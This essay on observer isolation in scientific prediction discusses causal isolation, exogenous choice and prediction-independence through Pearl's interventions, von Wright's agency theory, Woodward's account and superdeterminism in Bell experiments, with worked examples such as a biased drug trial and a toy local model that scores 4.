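# Observer isolation in scientific prediction, and agents that act on the systems they predict

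## What it means to study a system from outside

Scientists usually assume that they are outside the system they are predicting. An astronomer's calculation of where the moon will be, for example, does not affect where the moon goes. Philosophers of science and decision theorists ask when this assumption holds, since every real forecaster is part of the world being forecast, and many forecasters act on their predictions.

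An observatory announces the minute when the moon will cover the sun over a certain city. A week before an election, a newspaper announces that one candidate has an 85 per cent chance of winning. At breakfast, a woman with a job offer tries to predict whether she will accept it that night.

The three forecasts differ in difficulty, but they also differ in ways that better data and a faster computer would not remove. The eclipse forecast may fill the city's hotels, but it does not change when the shadow arrives. The election forecast reaches the voters it is about, and some of them may stay at home because of it. The woman's forecast is one of the thoughts that lead to her decision.

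Voters respond to forecasts. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2021), in *Projecting Confidence*, ran experiments in which forecasts made people more certain of an election's outcome, confused many of them and lowered turnout. Morton, Muller and colleagues (2015), in *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting*, studied real elections in France. Until the law changed, voters in some French overseas territories went to the polls after exit polls from the mainland had made the result public. The researchers estimated that knowing the exit polls lowered turnout there by about 11 percentage points. An ordinary forecast would probably have a smaller effect, because an exit poll covers votes already cast and leaves much less doubt than a forecast made a week ahead.

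### Laplace's intelligence and Schrödinger's onlooker

A *system* is whatever part of the world an investigator picks out for study. In his lecture *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect*, Judea Pearl (2009) describes the scientist as carving a piece from the universe and treating the rest as background. A *prediction* is a statement of what the system will do or how likely it is to do something.

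*Causal Determinism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines a world as *deterministic* if the way things are at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes the way things go afterwards. Determinism concerns the world and not anyone's knowledge of it, though people often confuse it with predictability. A deterministic world might contain nobody able to do the calculations needed to predict it, and parts of a world with real chance might still be easy to forecast.

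The best-known picture of determinism comes from *Essay on probabilities*, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace developed from a 1795 lecture. He asked readers to imagine an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the situation of every thing at a single instant, and could analyse it all. Nothing in the past or future would be uncertain to it. Laplace thought human astronomy gave a feeble idea of such a mind. He made no exception for human choices, since he held that even the freest will needs a motive to determine it, so the intelligence would also know in advance what a person will choose.

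Laplace did not say where this intelligence is, but its location matters more here than its powers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests that he probably had God in mind. It adds that no intelligence embedded in a world remotely like ours, not even an infinite one, could have the computing power to predict that world's actual future. An *external predictor* is an imagined predictor outside the universe, whose predictions are not events within it. An *embedded predictor*, like every actual forecaster, is part of the world it predicts, so its predictions are also events in that world.

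Yet scientists mostly write as if they were outside the systems they study. Erwin Schrödinger, one of the founders of quantum theory, called this habit *objectivation*. In *The Principle of Objectivation*, he described it as "a certain simplification" that people adopt to master the intricacy of nature. Without noticing, they leave the knower out of the world they are trying to understand and take the role of an onlooker who does not belong to it. *Absolute Present, Zen and Schrödinger's One Mind* (Bruza and Ramm, 2019) illustrates the habit with a school experiment. Pupils light a candle, then record its height and the temperature of the flame. Nobody tells them much about the observer, except that the observations do not depend on who that is.

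Schrödinger insisted that he was describing what science does, not laying down a rule for it. He also thought the simplification had serious drawbacks. The resulting picture of the world contains no colour, warmth or sound as anyone feels them, and no place where a mind could act on matter. These worries are more about consciousness than forecasting, but one detail of his account bears on forecasting. The knower's body stays in the picture as one physical object among others, and people act through their bodies when they publish forecasts, cast votes and sign contracts. Even if accepted in full, objectivation removes only the observer's mind, so it does not alone isolate a system from the person who studies it.

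### Three requirements in one word

What would isolate it? The word "isolation" runs together three requirements.

*Causal isolation* means that nothing outside a system influences it during the period studied, apart from what the experimenter sets at the start. Physicists call such a system closed. If *x* is the system's current state, its next state depends only on *x*.

Strictly speaking, almost no system is closed. In *The Open Systems View*, the philosophers of physics Cuffaro and Hartmann (2021) note that a closed system would exchange no energy, matter, heat or information with its surroundings, and that there are physical reasons to think only the whole cosmos qualifies. Gravity, for example, passes through every shield. They mention a thought experiment that goes back to the mathematician Émile Borel, in which a shift of a few grams of matter at about the distance of the star Sirius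 completely changes the exact state of the molecules in a vessel of gas on Earth within seconds. A pressure gauge on the vessel would show no change, so the gas can be treated as closed when predicting its pressure but not when predicting the path of one molecule. Cuffaro and Hartmann accept that an investigator may treat a system as closed when the influence of its surroundings is negligible for the investigation at hand. They also point out that biology and most of the social sciences never took closed systems as their model.

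Their larger thesis, that physics too should take open systems as fundamental, is in dispute. *Quantum Systems Other Than the Universe* (2024) objects that the "open" systems in their theory still have to be autonomous, meaning roughly that one can predict their future from their own present state without tracking the environment in detail. If so, the scarcity of perfectly closed systems is less of a problem than it seems. A forecaster needs a system with dependable laws of its own, and isolating the system is only one way to get one.

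*Exogenous choice* requires that what someone does to the system not be determined by the system or by anything else that affects the outcome. Pearl gives the case of patients who decide for themselves whether to take a drug. Their decisions may depend on their social and economic circumstances, which also affect their recovery, so a researcher who compares takers with non-takers cannot separate the drug's effect from that of the circumstances. Assigning the drug by coin toss removes this dependence, because nothing about the patient affects the coin.

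*Prediction-independence* means that the outcome would be the same whatever was predicted. If *y*(*p*) is the outcome that follows when the forecaster predicts *p*, then *y*(*p*) must have the same value for every *p*. The condition applies to a forecast and an outcome together, so the same forecast can meet it for one outcome and fail it for another. An eclipse forecast does not change the minute of totality, but it very likely changes the number of people in the street. An election forecast that keeps voters at home changes the turnout, but it changes the winner only if one side loses enough more votes than the other.

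Prediction-independence does not require causal isolation, as Laplace's favourite example shows. Edmond Halley recognised that the comets seen in 1531, 1607 and 1682 were the same one, and announced that it would return around the end of 1758. Alexis Clairaut then calculated how far Jupiter and Saturn would pull it off course, and predicted that it would pass closest to the sun near the beginning of April 1759. Laplace counted the comet's return as a triumph of the method. The comet was not causally isolated, since the two planets' gravity changed its path, and Clairaut succeeded by including their effect in his calculation. But his prediction could not affect the comet's path.

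Prediction-independence can also hold where exogenous choice fails. Suppose a statistician forecasts how many of Pearl's self-selecting patients will recover, and locks the forecast in a drawer. The forecast doesn't affect who recovers, but the patients' choice of treatment still depends on their circumstances. In the experiments of Westwood and colleagues, exogenous choice held and prediction-independence failed, because the experimenters decided who would see a forecast, and the forecast changed what people did. A drug trial that assigns treatment by coin toss has exogenous choice without causal isolation, because the patients go home, eat what they like and catch colds from each other.

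If anything is causally isolated, the universe as a whole is. But Pearl observes that interventions disappear when a model includes the entire universe, because the manipulator and the manipulated are then parts of the same system and nobody is outside it to choose an intervention. Complete causal isolation therefore rules out exogenous choice rather than guaranteeing it.

### Ignorance, disturbance and interference

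Prediction-independence is the least familiar of the three requirements, and people easily mistake its failure for something more ordinary. In *Author Response to Commentaries*, the philosopher Jenann Ismael (2024) distinguishes this failure from two other ways an observer can fail to know something.

Ismael's examples of *ignorance* are a view blocked by an obstacle and a thing beyond the range of the senses. There is a fact to know, whatever the observer thinks about it, but the observer is badly placed to discover it. *Disturbance* happens when someone checks the pressure in a bicycle tyre and lets air escape while connecting the gauge, or opens the fridge to see whether the light inside is on. Here too there was a fact to know, such as the tyre's original pressure, but connecting the gauge changed the pressure, so the reading missed the original value. In *interference*, the fact cannot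 be fixed independently of the act of representing it. Ismael's examples include election predictions that affect how people vote.

The purest example in Ismael's *The Open Universe* is a computer that stores facts about everything from the laws of physics to the monkeys of Costa Rica and answers any factual question on a screen. Someone asks it whether the answer it is about to display is "no". Either answer would be wrong, since "no" would deny something true and "yes" would affirm something false. Yet the question is about an ordinary physical event, a word appearing on a screen, and a second computer next to the first could answer it correctly.

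More data would not fix the first computer's prediction. The computer also didn't change an existing fact by measuring it, as the gauge did, because there was no displayed answer until it gave one. Locking the computer and its questioner in a perfectly shielded vault would isolate the system causally, but prediction-independence would still fail. With the tyre, the gauge breaks causal isolation, but prediction-independence holds because the same amount of air escapes whatever pressure the cyclist expected.

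Ismael doubts that, in a connected world, one can exclude the awkward question and leave the rest of the computer's knowledge intact. A camera may record the word on the screen, a person in the room may repeat it to others, and the current in the circuits differs according to which word appears, so facts about all of those depend on the answer too. Interference need not produce contradictions, however. A favourable prediction by an influential analyst can drive a share price up and so help to make itself true. Ismael calls this positive interference, and the self-defeating kind negative interference.

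Disturbance and interference are especially easy to confuse when the system being predicted is a person. Schrödinger's *Science and Humanism* (1952) reports an argument from Niels Bohr that a person's voluntary actions cannot be predicted from the particles in his body, even in principle, because observing them all accurately enough would tear the body apart. Schrödinger could not fault the individual steps but still found the argument unsatisfying. It is an argument from disturbance, because it depends on the observation damaging the body. Even if a scanner could read a woman's brain without moving a single atom, telling her the prediction would still affect her, and she might decide differently because of it.

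Ismael later uses interference to argue that the future is open for agents, but she says it can be ignored for most scientific purposes. A cosmologist can pretend to look at the universe from outside, because nothing a cosmologist thinks will alter its large-scale structure. She contrasts our situation with that of angels, imagined by the philosopher Huw Price, that observe the world but never act in it. The angels could leave their own thoughts out of their description of the world and lose nothing, but people cannot always do so, because what they think affects what they do.

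### The question

A farmer who forecasts a dry summer and decides to irrigate is acting sensibly, but she meets none of the three requirements. Her field is not causally isolated, because she is watering it. Her choice is not exogenous, because the weather that prompted it also affects the crop. The harvest is not prediction-independent, because if she had forecast rain, she would have left the pump off and harvested less.

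A model of the farmer describes her, the weather and the field together, so that one can derive what will happen or how likely it is. The modeller could be a hydrologist in another country who never speaks to her, or the farmer herself as she decides what to do. Which of the three requirements, if any, would prevent either of them from modelling an agent that acts on its own predictions?

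## Why experiments keep the experimenter's choice outside the model

It makes sense for the farmer to irrigate when she expects drought, but this would spoil a study of irrigation because her watered years are mostly her dry years. Anyone who used her records to compare watered harvests with unwatered ones might conclude that water is bad for crops. Experimenters face this problem whenever someone chooses a treatment for a reason, and they usually address it by basing the choice on something irrelevant to the outcome.

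### A doctor who picks the patients

Suppose 1,000 people have an illness, half of them mildly and half severely. Eighty per cent of the mild cases recover, and 40 per cent of the severe ones. A new drug has no effect. A doctor who doesn't know this gives it to 90 per cent of the mild patients and 10 per cent of the severe ones, perhaps because she expects the mild ones to respond better. The table compares her choices with assignment by a fair coin.

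| | Mild | Severe | Recovered | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor chooses: treated | 450 | 50 | 380 | 76% |
| Doctor chooses: untreated | 50 | 450 | 220 | 44% |
| Coin chooses: treated | 250 | 250 | 300 | 60% |
| Coin chooses: untreated | 250 | 250 | 300 | 60% |

When the doctor chooses who gets the drug, a useless drug seems to raise the recovery rate by 32 percentage points. A doctor who instead saved the drug for the severe cases would make it seem to lower the rate by the same amount. When a coin flip decides, the difference disappears, though in a real trial of this size chance would usually leave the two groups a few points apart.

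In both versions somebody gives pills to about 500 people, so the experimenter still acts on the patients when a coin decides who gets them. Her effect on the patients is what she wants to measure. The coin removes the influence of the patients' condition on who gets the pills. It also removes the influence of any common cause on that choice. Without the coin, if hospitals in rich districts had both more of the drug and healthier patients, wealth would affect both treatment and recovery, and the comparison would mislead even if no doctor had looked at a patient's chart.

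The table is misleading because the doctor acted on a prediction, which made her choices correlate with severity. A computer that sorted patients by the same rule would produce the same table, so the error doesn't come from her free will.

A researcher who knew how the doctor chose patients could do without the coin. Among the mild patients, 360 of the 450 treated and 40 of the 50 untreated recovered, or 80 per cent of each group. Among the severe patients, 20 of the 50 treated and 180 of the 450 untreated recovered, or 40 per cent of each. Comparing patients of the same severity gives the right answer, with the doctor's habits inside the model. But without the coin, the researcher must know enough about those habits. If the doctor treated the 50 severe patients who looked strongest, the comparison within the severe group is biased too.

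Pearl divides the randomised experiment, which he credits to the statistician Ronald Fisher, into two parts. The experimenters override what the patients would have done, by treating some who would never have sought treatment and giving a placebo to others who would have. They also toss a coin to decide whom to override and in which direction. The doctor in the example did only the first part, because she replaced the patients' choices with a rule that still depended on how ill they were.

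### Replacing an equation

Pearl also describes interventions mathematically, using the example of a circuit with two components. A multiplier doubles its input, so *Y* = 2*X*, and an adder adds one to the result, so *Z* = *Y* + 1. If *X* is 3, then *Y* is 6 and *Z* is 7. If someone then reaches in and holds *Y* at 0, the multiplier no longer controls *Y*, so Pearl replaces the equation *Y* = 2*X* with *Y* = 0 and leaves the adder's equation alone. *Z* is then 1, while *X* is still 3. He calls this surgery on the equations and credits the idea to the economist Herman Wold, who proposed "wiping out" equations in 1960.

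Someone who only watches the circuit and sees *Y* at 0 can infer that *X* is 0 as well, but someone who sets *Y* to 0 learns nothing about *X*. Pearl's example of the same difference is wet grass. Seeing the grass wet is evidence of rain, but wetting it doesn't change the chance of rain. He writes the act of wetting it as *do*(Wet), so P(Rain | *do*(Wet)) equals P(Rain), while P(Rain | Wet) is higher.

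Algebra alone doesn't determine which equation to delete. The pair *X* = *Y*/2 and *Y* = *Z* − 1 has the same solutions as the original pair, but it describes a circuit that runs backwards, in which holding *Y* at 0 makes *X* zero and leaves *Z* free to take any value. So Pearl also needs a diagram to record which mechanism sets which variable. He must also assume that the mechanisms are independent, so that someone can disconnect the multiplier without disturbing the adder. He can then define *Y* as a cause of *Z* if, after the equation for *Y* is deleted, the solution for *Z* depends on the value substituted for *Y*.

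The experimenter appears only as the number 0. Pearl writes no equation for why she chose it, so her choice lies outside the model. Leaving it out is safe as long as nothing that influenced her affects *Z* except through *Y*. This condition is fairly weak. In Pearl's circuit, she could even safely look at *X* before choosing, because *X* affects *Z* only through *Y*. The doctor's case is different because severity affects recovery whether or not anyone takes the drug.

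Bertrand Russell argued in 1913 that advanced physics has no use for the word "cause". The equations of physics can be read in either direction, and Pearl imagines Russell asking how there can be one model with the equation for *A* removed and another with the equation for *B* removed, when there is only one world. Pearl concedes the point for a model of the whole universe. Such a model leaves nobody outside to intervene, and he accepts that causality disappears from it along with interventions.

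Pearl answers that scientists rarely study the whole universe, and an outside intervention makes sense again once they study only a part of it. His example is a drawing by Descartes of a person's eye and hand. If the investigator studies only the object in front of the person, the hand's motion causes a ray of light to change its angle. If she studies only the brain, the ray causes the hand to move. Pearl concludes that the choice of what to study determines the direction of cause and effect. The two descriptions are compatible, since the hand can move the light and the light can then guide the hand, so this doesn't make causes a matter of taste.

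So Pearl's concession applies only to a complete model. A model of a farmer, her field and the local weather leaves out nearly everything, including its user, so someone outside the model can still intervene in what it describes.

### Von Wright's agent outside the system

Pearl treats the experimenter's place outside the model as a result of how scientists divide up the world. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright thought that causal knowledge depends on it. His argument runs through his book *Explanation and Understanding* (1971) and a later paper, *On the Logic and Epistemology of the Causal Relation*. Put in steps, with *p* for the state in which a system starts and *q* for the state that follows, it goes roughly like this:

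1. The later states of a closed system come from its starting state without help from outside. To call a system closed is therefore to make a causal claim about it.
2. Watching cannot establish that claim. However often *q* has followed *p*, something else may have caused them both, or *q* may have been on its way regardless.
3. To rule out a common cause, someone must produce *p* on an occasion when it would not have arisen by itself. Whatever usually brings *p* about was then not at work.
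4. To rule out that *q* was on its way regardless, someone must also hold back on a similar occasion, leave *p* absent, and find that *q* generally fails to appear.
5. Whoever does this must be outside the system. If her act were one of the states that the system runs through by itself, then *p* would have arisen by itself after all.

Von Wright argues that we can support the claim that systems are closed only if there is "some agent, outside these systems, who can operate them". Buzzoni (2014) quotes this passage in *The Agency Theory of Causality, Anthropomorphism, and Simultaneity* and endorses most of the conclusions von Wright draws from it.

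A barometer shows why the third step matters. Its needle regularly drops before rain because falling air pressure causes both. *Taking Control* (Strandin, 2020), a thesis on theories of this kind, uses the barometer as an example of the confusion that von Wright's experimenter avoids. If she pushes the needle down by hand on a fine day, the air pressure doesn't fall and no rain comes.

Von Wright calls the dependence of causes on action "epistemological, rather than ontological". It concerns how people know about causes, and he says that causes also operate in regions no human will ever reach. Astronomers did not set Halley's comet in motion, but he explains that they can still speak of causes because they rely on laws, such as those of falling bodies, that people first tested in laboratories.

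The weakest part of the argument is the requirement that *p* would not have arisen by itself, because it is unclear how the experimenter knows this. Von Wright answers that she is confident of it from experience, that she may be wrong, and that action would be impossible if such confidence were not generally reliable. Keil, in *Making Something Happen*, objects that her confidence can always be mistaken, and cites psychological research on illusions of control, in which people are wrong about even their simplest actions. Strandin points out that the occasions when she acts and when she holds back must also be alike in every relevant background condition, and she may not know what those conditions are.

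Randomisation deals with both problems better than confidence does. A researcher who assigns patients by coin toss does not know what would have happened to any single patient. She relies on the two groups being alike on average, and she can treat one and withhold treatment from the other at the same time. This keeps the sound part of von Wright's argument, that the starting state must come from somewhere unconnected with the outcome. It also suggests that an agent's conviction that she is free was never essential.

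Under this argument, the experimenter is still part of the world. A physicist who releases a pendulum is not part of the system she is studying, but a colleague could study her and the pendulum together.

### Whether acting is a kind of causing

Von Wright would have disagreed with part of that last suggestion. He held that the concept of causation presupposes the concept of freedom, because people understand cause and effect only through the idea of doing things. If so, a purely causal account of an agent is backwards, because it explains action in terms of a concept that people understand only through action.

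Critics replied that von Wright's account was circular, because to do or produce something is already to cause it, so he had explained causes in terms of causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *An Early Version of an Agency Theory* gives his answer, which is that the link between an action and its result is logical. If a man opens a window, the window's being open is part of what he did, and if it stayed shut, he didn't open it. As Strandin explains, von Wright distinguished this result from the action's further consequences, such as the room getting cold. The link between the open window and the cold room is causal, whether a person or a gust of wind opened the window.

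This answer doesn't give von Wright all he needs. Something in the man could still have caused the window to move, even though nobody can open a window that stays shut. Similarly, a footprint is by definition the mark of a foot, yet the foot still causes the mark. The philosopher Donald Davidson used this kind of reply in 1963 against the claim that reasons cannot cause actions. Raatikainen's *Explanation and Understanding Revisited* summarises it as the point that logical connections hold between descriptions of events, while causal connections hold between the events themselves. Davidson was discussing the link between a reason and an action, but his reply seems to work equally well for the link between an action and its result.

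Von Wright had another argument for keeping reasons out of the causal order. Until a person acts on a reason, she may still change her mind, so the reason doesn't necessitate the action. Once she has acted, reason and action are connected by meaning, because if she had not acted, that would have counted as changing her mind. Raatikainen observes that von Wright assumed a general law must link a cause to its effect, an assumption philosophers of science have largely given up. If a king declares war because he believes his neighbour is planning an invasion, and would not have declared it otherwise, then his belief is a cause of the war, even though no law says that kings with such beliefs always fight. Likewise, the doctor's expectations about mild patients helped to cause her choices. "Ninety per cent of the mild and 10 per cent of the severe" is a crude causal model of a doctor, but it was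 enough to calculate the bias she introduced.

Von Wright also conceded that some human behaviour can be described in terms of cause and effect. A starved man, he wrote, will seize the first chance of food, and a man threatened with a gun will raise his arms. He accepted that this "reified" view of people could be fruitful in psychology and social science. In lectures published as *Of Human Freedom* (1984), he treated the bodily side of an action as an event in nature, presumably with causes in the nervous system. In the closing pages of *Causality and Determinism*, reprinted in The Information Philosopher's *G. H. von Wright*, he went further, allowing that any change resulting from someone's action might also have had a sufficient natural cause, provided the agent had not already anticipated that cause at work.

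He never gave up the claim that, to regard things as causes, a person must think of herself as free to interfere with them. That may be right, and it might make it awkward for her to treat her own present choice as one more effect, but it doesn't stop her from treating somebody else's choice that way.

Keil defends a stronger link with freedom. He argues that causal claims rest on judgements about what would have happened otherwise. If determinism were true, nothing could have happened differently unless the entire past, back to the Big Bang, had been different, and such judgements would be pointless. He thinks our readiness to make them suggests that we see ourselves as able to act differently in exactly the same circumstances, though he admits that this doesn't prove we are.

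Suppose a deterministic coin toss assigns patients to treatment. The coin would have landed the other way only if the thumb had flicked it harder, which would have required a different past. The researcher can still compare treated and untreated patients, as long as those differences in the past don't make one group systematically healthier or sicker than the other. A harder flick of the thumb wouldn't do that. Pearl's division between a model and its background lets her leave the altered history out of the model, because it doesn't affect the comparison.

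### Interventions without people

The philosopher of science James Woodward defines an intervention without reference to an agent. Popa, in *Causality, Human Action, and Experimentation*, quotes his four conditions for an intervention on one variable with respect to another. In the drug trial, the intervention is the coin toss, which must meet all four. The coin alone must determine who gets the drug, so that severity and the patients' wishes no longer affect who receives it. The toss must not affect recovery except through the drug, which is one reason for the placebo, since patients who knew they weren't getting the drug might become discouraged. Nothing that affects recovery other than through the drug may influence the coin. And the toss must leave the other causes of recovery unchanged.

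The doctor's choice violates the ban on shared causes, because severity influences both her choice and the patient's recovery. Woodward does allow an intervention to have causes of its own, as the coin toss does, including the thumb and the air. He also allows interventions that involve no human being. In a sentence that Buzzoni quotes, he writes that "there is nothing logically special about human action or agency". Strandin concludes that a voluntary act can fail to be an intervention and that a natural event can be one.

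The London cholera epidemic that the physician John Snow studied in the nineteenth century came close to being a natural experiment. Snow traced cases to the source of each household's water, and in one investigation to a company whose supply had become contaminated upstream. According to Mikhalevich, in *Intervention and Experiment*, a household's water source did not depend on factors such as social class, so residents were in effect already sorted into a treatment group and a control group. She argues that Snow would have got the same results by sending tainted water to randomly chosen homes, but that doing so would have been monstrous. Mikhalevich reserves "intervention" for deliberate acts, so she would say that Snow established a cause without one. Woodward could call the water supply itself an intervention if it met his conditions. On either view, a sound causal inference didn't require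 anybody's free choice.

Woodward's other complaint against von Wright concerns causes that nobody can manipulate. Vesuvius destroyed Pompeii, but people can't make volcanoes erupt. Von Wright replied that the disaster breaks down into smaller causes of familiar kinds, such as a stone falling on a man's head or a roof giving way under a load. Woodward, who wrote the encyclopedia's account of the exchange, doubts that this works for galaxies attracting each other, because their attraction resembles a stone's fall only in that the same law of gravity is at work, and that causal similarity has nothing to do with anyone's experience of acting. Popa thinks this is unfair to von Wright, who also said that a claim about what would follow if someone could produce a cause is true or false whether or not anyone ever gains the ability. On that reading, von Wright was already close to Woodward's view.

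Buzzoni sides with von Wright and rejects Woodward's separation of causation from human agency. In Buzzoni's view, an experiment is a question someone puts to nature, and without free, purposeful action nobody would set up the apparatus or vary anything systematically. This is hard to dispute as a description of how laboratories come to exist, but someone's reasons for building an apparatus can be purposeful without affecting what it measures. Snow, for example, learned about cholera from water pipes that had been laid for other reasons.

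Another objection is that Woodward defines causes in terms of interventions and interventions in terms of causes. Strandin argues that this circle is vicious, so the theory can't define causation, although part of it still works as an account of how to infer causes. Raatikainen thinks the circle is harmless because Woodward never set out to explain causation in non-causal terms. The dispute makes little difference to someone planning a trial. She already has to know some causal facts, such as that severe illness makes recovery less likely, and she can use them to judge whether a way of choosing patients would bias the results.

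### A second scientist

We can extend Pearl's circuit example by adding a second scientist who studies the first. The first scientist sets *Y* with a dial. Unknown to her, room temperature also affects the output, so that *Z* = *Y* + *U* + 1, where *U* is the number of degrees above some baseline. Out of habit, she glances at a thermometer each morning and turns the dial to match it. So *Y* = *U*, and she records *Z* = 2*Y* + 1. She concludes that each step of the dial adds two to the output, when it adds one.

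The second scientist's model includes the room, the thermometer, the first scientist's habit and the circuit. It treats her choice as an effect like any other, and it explains her mistake. He can test the model by secretly adjusting the thermometer to read one degree too high. She then turns the dial up by one while the room's temperature stays the same, and *Z* rises by one. If she had instead set the dial by the last digit on her breakfast receipt, her choice would still have been an effect of earlier events, but she would have got the right answer, because the receipt can influence the circuit only through the dial.

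A model can include the experimenter together with her apparatus. In the warm room, leaving her out caused the error. The second scientist still needs his own decision to tamper with the thermometer to be independent of anything else that affects the output, and his model does not contain that decision. A third scientist could build a model that includes it. No scientist in this series tests a model that already includes the test, but each can be included in someone else's model. Von Wright reached much the same view in *Causality and Determinism*. Whenever investigators discover a cause behind something they had thought was up to them, they rely on the assumption that something else will not change unless they change it. He inferred that determinism can be established only for "fragments of the world", but he did not say that these fragments must exclude people.

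The hydrologist who wants to model the farmer is in the second scientist's position. He can include her forecasts, her habit of watering when she expects drought, and the rainfall that affects both her decisions and her crop. To learn what the water contributes, he needs some variation in watering that is unrelated to the weather. A pump that sometimes breaks down might provide it without anyone making a choice, but he would have to check whether it breaks down more often in dry summers, when it runs all day. If it does, the breakdowns are no better than the doctor's choices. He can't use his model to check this if it treats the breakdowns as random from the start. He has to inspect the pump or assume that its failures are independent of the drought, much as physicists in Bell experiments assume that their choice of what to measure is independent of the particles they are measuring.

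## Whether measurement choices must be independent of what is measured

A hydrologist who suspects that his pump fails more often in dry summers can inspect the pump. Physicists who run Bell experiments have a similar worry, that their choice of measurements may depend on the state of the particles they measure. They can't check this by inspection, because the state is hidden and they can measure each particle only once.

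### The score in a Bell experiment

In a Bell experiment, a source produces pairs of particles and sends one particle of each pair to a detector on the left and the other to a detector on the right. Each detector has two settings, 0 and 1, and records either +1 or −1. In the best versions, a random process picks the settings while the particles are in flight. The detectors are so far apart that even a signal traveling at the speed of light could not carry one detector's setting to the other in time to affect the result there.

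After many pairs, the experimenters calculate a correlation for each combination of settings. *E*(0,1), for example, is the share of pairs with matching results minus the share with differing results when the left detector is at 0 and the right one at 1. They then combine the four correlations into a score:

*S* = *E*(0,0) + *E*(0,1) + *E*(1,0) − *E*(1,1)

A theory is *local* if nothing that happens at one detector can affect the other faster than light. Local theories seem to limit *S* to 2. Quantum mechanics allows values up to 2√2, or about 2.83, and experiments since the early 1980s have repeatedly measured values above 2.

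The limit of 2 comes from simple algebra. Suppose each particle leaves the source with a fixed result for each setting it might meet. Call the left particle's results *A*₀ and *A*₁ and the right particle's *B*₀ and *B*₁, each of them +1 or −1. Because the theory is local, *A*₀ and *A*₁ don't depend on the right detector's setting, and the same holds in reverse. The pair then contributes

*A*₀(*B*₀ + *B*₁) + *A*₁(*B*₀ − *B*₁)

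The second bracket is zero if *B*₀ and *B*₁ are equal, and the first is zero if they differ. Either way the total is 2 or −2, so the average over many pairs cannot exceed 2. Letting chance influence the results locally doesn't raise the limit.

But nobody ever measures all four results on one pair. Each pair meets one combination of settings, so the four correlations come from four different groups of pairs. The algebra applies only if the groups are alike. Hossenfelder and Palmer (2019), in *Rethinking Superdeterminism*, write the assumption as

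ρ(λ | *a*, *b*) = ρ(λ)

Here *a* and *b* are the two settings, and λ is the hidden state, meaning everything else that helps determine the results. The formula states *statistical independence*, which means that how often each hidden state occurs does not depend on the settings the experimenters choose. Equivalently, knowing the hidden state would not help anyone guess the settings.

Most physicists respond to the high scores by giving up locality. Those who give up statistical independence instead are called superdeterminists.

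### A local model that scores 4

Without the assumption, hidden states can produce the highest score that arithmetic permits. Suppose the hidden state of each pair contains a random value *s*, which is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the two settings that will be used to measure the pair. The left particle always gives the result *s*. The right particle also gives *s*, unless both settings are 1, when it gives −*s*. The results match for three combinations of settings and differ for the fourth, so *S* = 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4.

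Nothing passes between the detectors in this model, because each particle's result depends only on what it carried from the source. Someone watching one detector would see equal numbers of +1 and −1, and the settings could pass any test of randomness. But the four groups of pairs share no hidden states, so a state found among the pairs measured at (0,0) would never occur among those measured at (1,1).

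A weaker version reproduces the quantum score of 2.83. If the hidden state contains the settings for only a fraction *f* of the pairs, and the other pairs give matching results, then *S* = 2 + 2*f*, which reaches 2.83 when *f* is about 41 per cent. Nothing in the model limits *f* to that value. Baas and Le Bihan (2020), in *What does the world look like according to superdeterminism?*, raise this objection to superdeterminism generally. Quantum mechanics explains why scores stop at 2.83, but it is unclear how a superdeterministic theory would impose any limit below 4.

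### The argument from free experimenters

Bell said in a 1985 BBC interview that this escape route would take "absolute determinism in the universe, the complete absence of free will". Stephen Hawking and George Ellis wrote in 1973 that the whole philosophy of science assumes people are free to perform any experiment. Anton Zeilinger, who ran some of the best-known Bell experiments, argued that without this freedom nature could determine which questions experimenters ask and so lead them to a false picture of the world. The philosopher Tim Maudlin has argued that without statistical independence, empirical science "can no longer be done at all".

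These statements combine the claims that experimenters need free will, that samples must be representative, and that any correlation between settings and particles would require a conspiracy. Someone could accept that samples must be representative and have no opinion about free will.

The claim about free will is the weakest. Baas and Le Bihan list the ways physicists have chosen their settings, including computer algorithms, quantum devices, light from stars in the Milky Way and the pixels of a digitised film. In one experiment, about 100,000 people supplied the choices. If a Bell experiment needed free will to be sound, only the one that used human choices would be sound.

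Free will wouldn't guarantee independence either. The doctor who gave her drug mostly to mild cases may have chosen freely, but her sample was still biased. Independence can also hold without free will or chance. Baas and Le Bihan use the example of a Galton board, in which balls drop through rows of pegs into boxes at the bottom. Newton's laws determine every bounce, yet the bounces to left and right have the statistics of independent coin tosses for all but very unusual starting conditions.

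Bell required less independence than his interview suggests. *From statistical dependence to the space of possible superdeterministic theories* (Waegell and McQueen, 2025) quotes a 1990 paper in which he expected any serious theory to allow pseudorandomness in complicated systems such as computers. That would provide variables "sufficiently free for the purpose at hand", even in a deterministic theory.

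Waegell and McQueen do think free will could suffer if independence failed. Some philosophers hold that a person in a deterministic world acts freely if she would have done otherwise had she wanted to. In the toy model, an experimenter who measured a pair at (0,0) could not have measured that pair at (1,1), however much she wanted to, because a different choice would have come with a different pair. On this view, she lacks a freedom she would have in an ordinary deterministic world. Other philosophers define free will by how an action fits with a person's deeper desires, and by that definition she loses no freedom. Even if a failure of independence would reduce freedom, it doesn't follow that independence needs free experimenters.

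### Representative samples

In Maudlin's example, researchers find that mice exposed to cigarette smoke get cancer more often than unexposed mice. This doesn't show that smoke causes cancer if the mice already prone to cancer somehow always end up in the smoke-filled cages, however the researchers assign them.

*Bell's Theorem, Quantum Probabilities, and Superdeterminism* (Chen, 2020) shows how the same thing could happen with photons, using a version of the experiment with three settings. Each photon in a pair meets a polarising filter at 0, 30 or 60 degrees and either passes through or is absorbed. Quantum mechanics predicts that the two results will differ for 25 per cent of pairs when the filters are at 0 and 30 degrees or at 30 and 60, and for 75 per cent when they are at 0 and 60. But if both photons carry the same fixed result for each angle, it seems the last figure can be at most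 50 per cent, because a pair whose results differ between 0 and 60 degrees must also differ either between 0 and 30 or between 30 and 60.

Chen then imagines 100,000 pairs that do carry fixed results, and picks three groups of 100 from them, one for each arrangement of the filters.

| Filter angles | Results differ in the 100 pairs measured | Results would differ among all 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
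| 0° and 30° | 25% | 50% |
| 30° and 60° | 25% | 50% |
| 0° and 60° | 75% | 50% |

Every measured group agrees with quantum mechanics, but the population as a whole does not. The experimenters would conclude from three misleading samples that the world is non-local.

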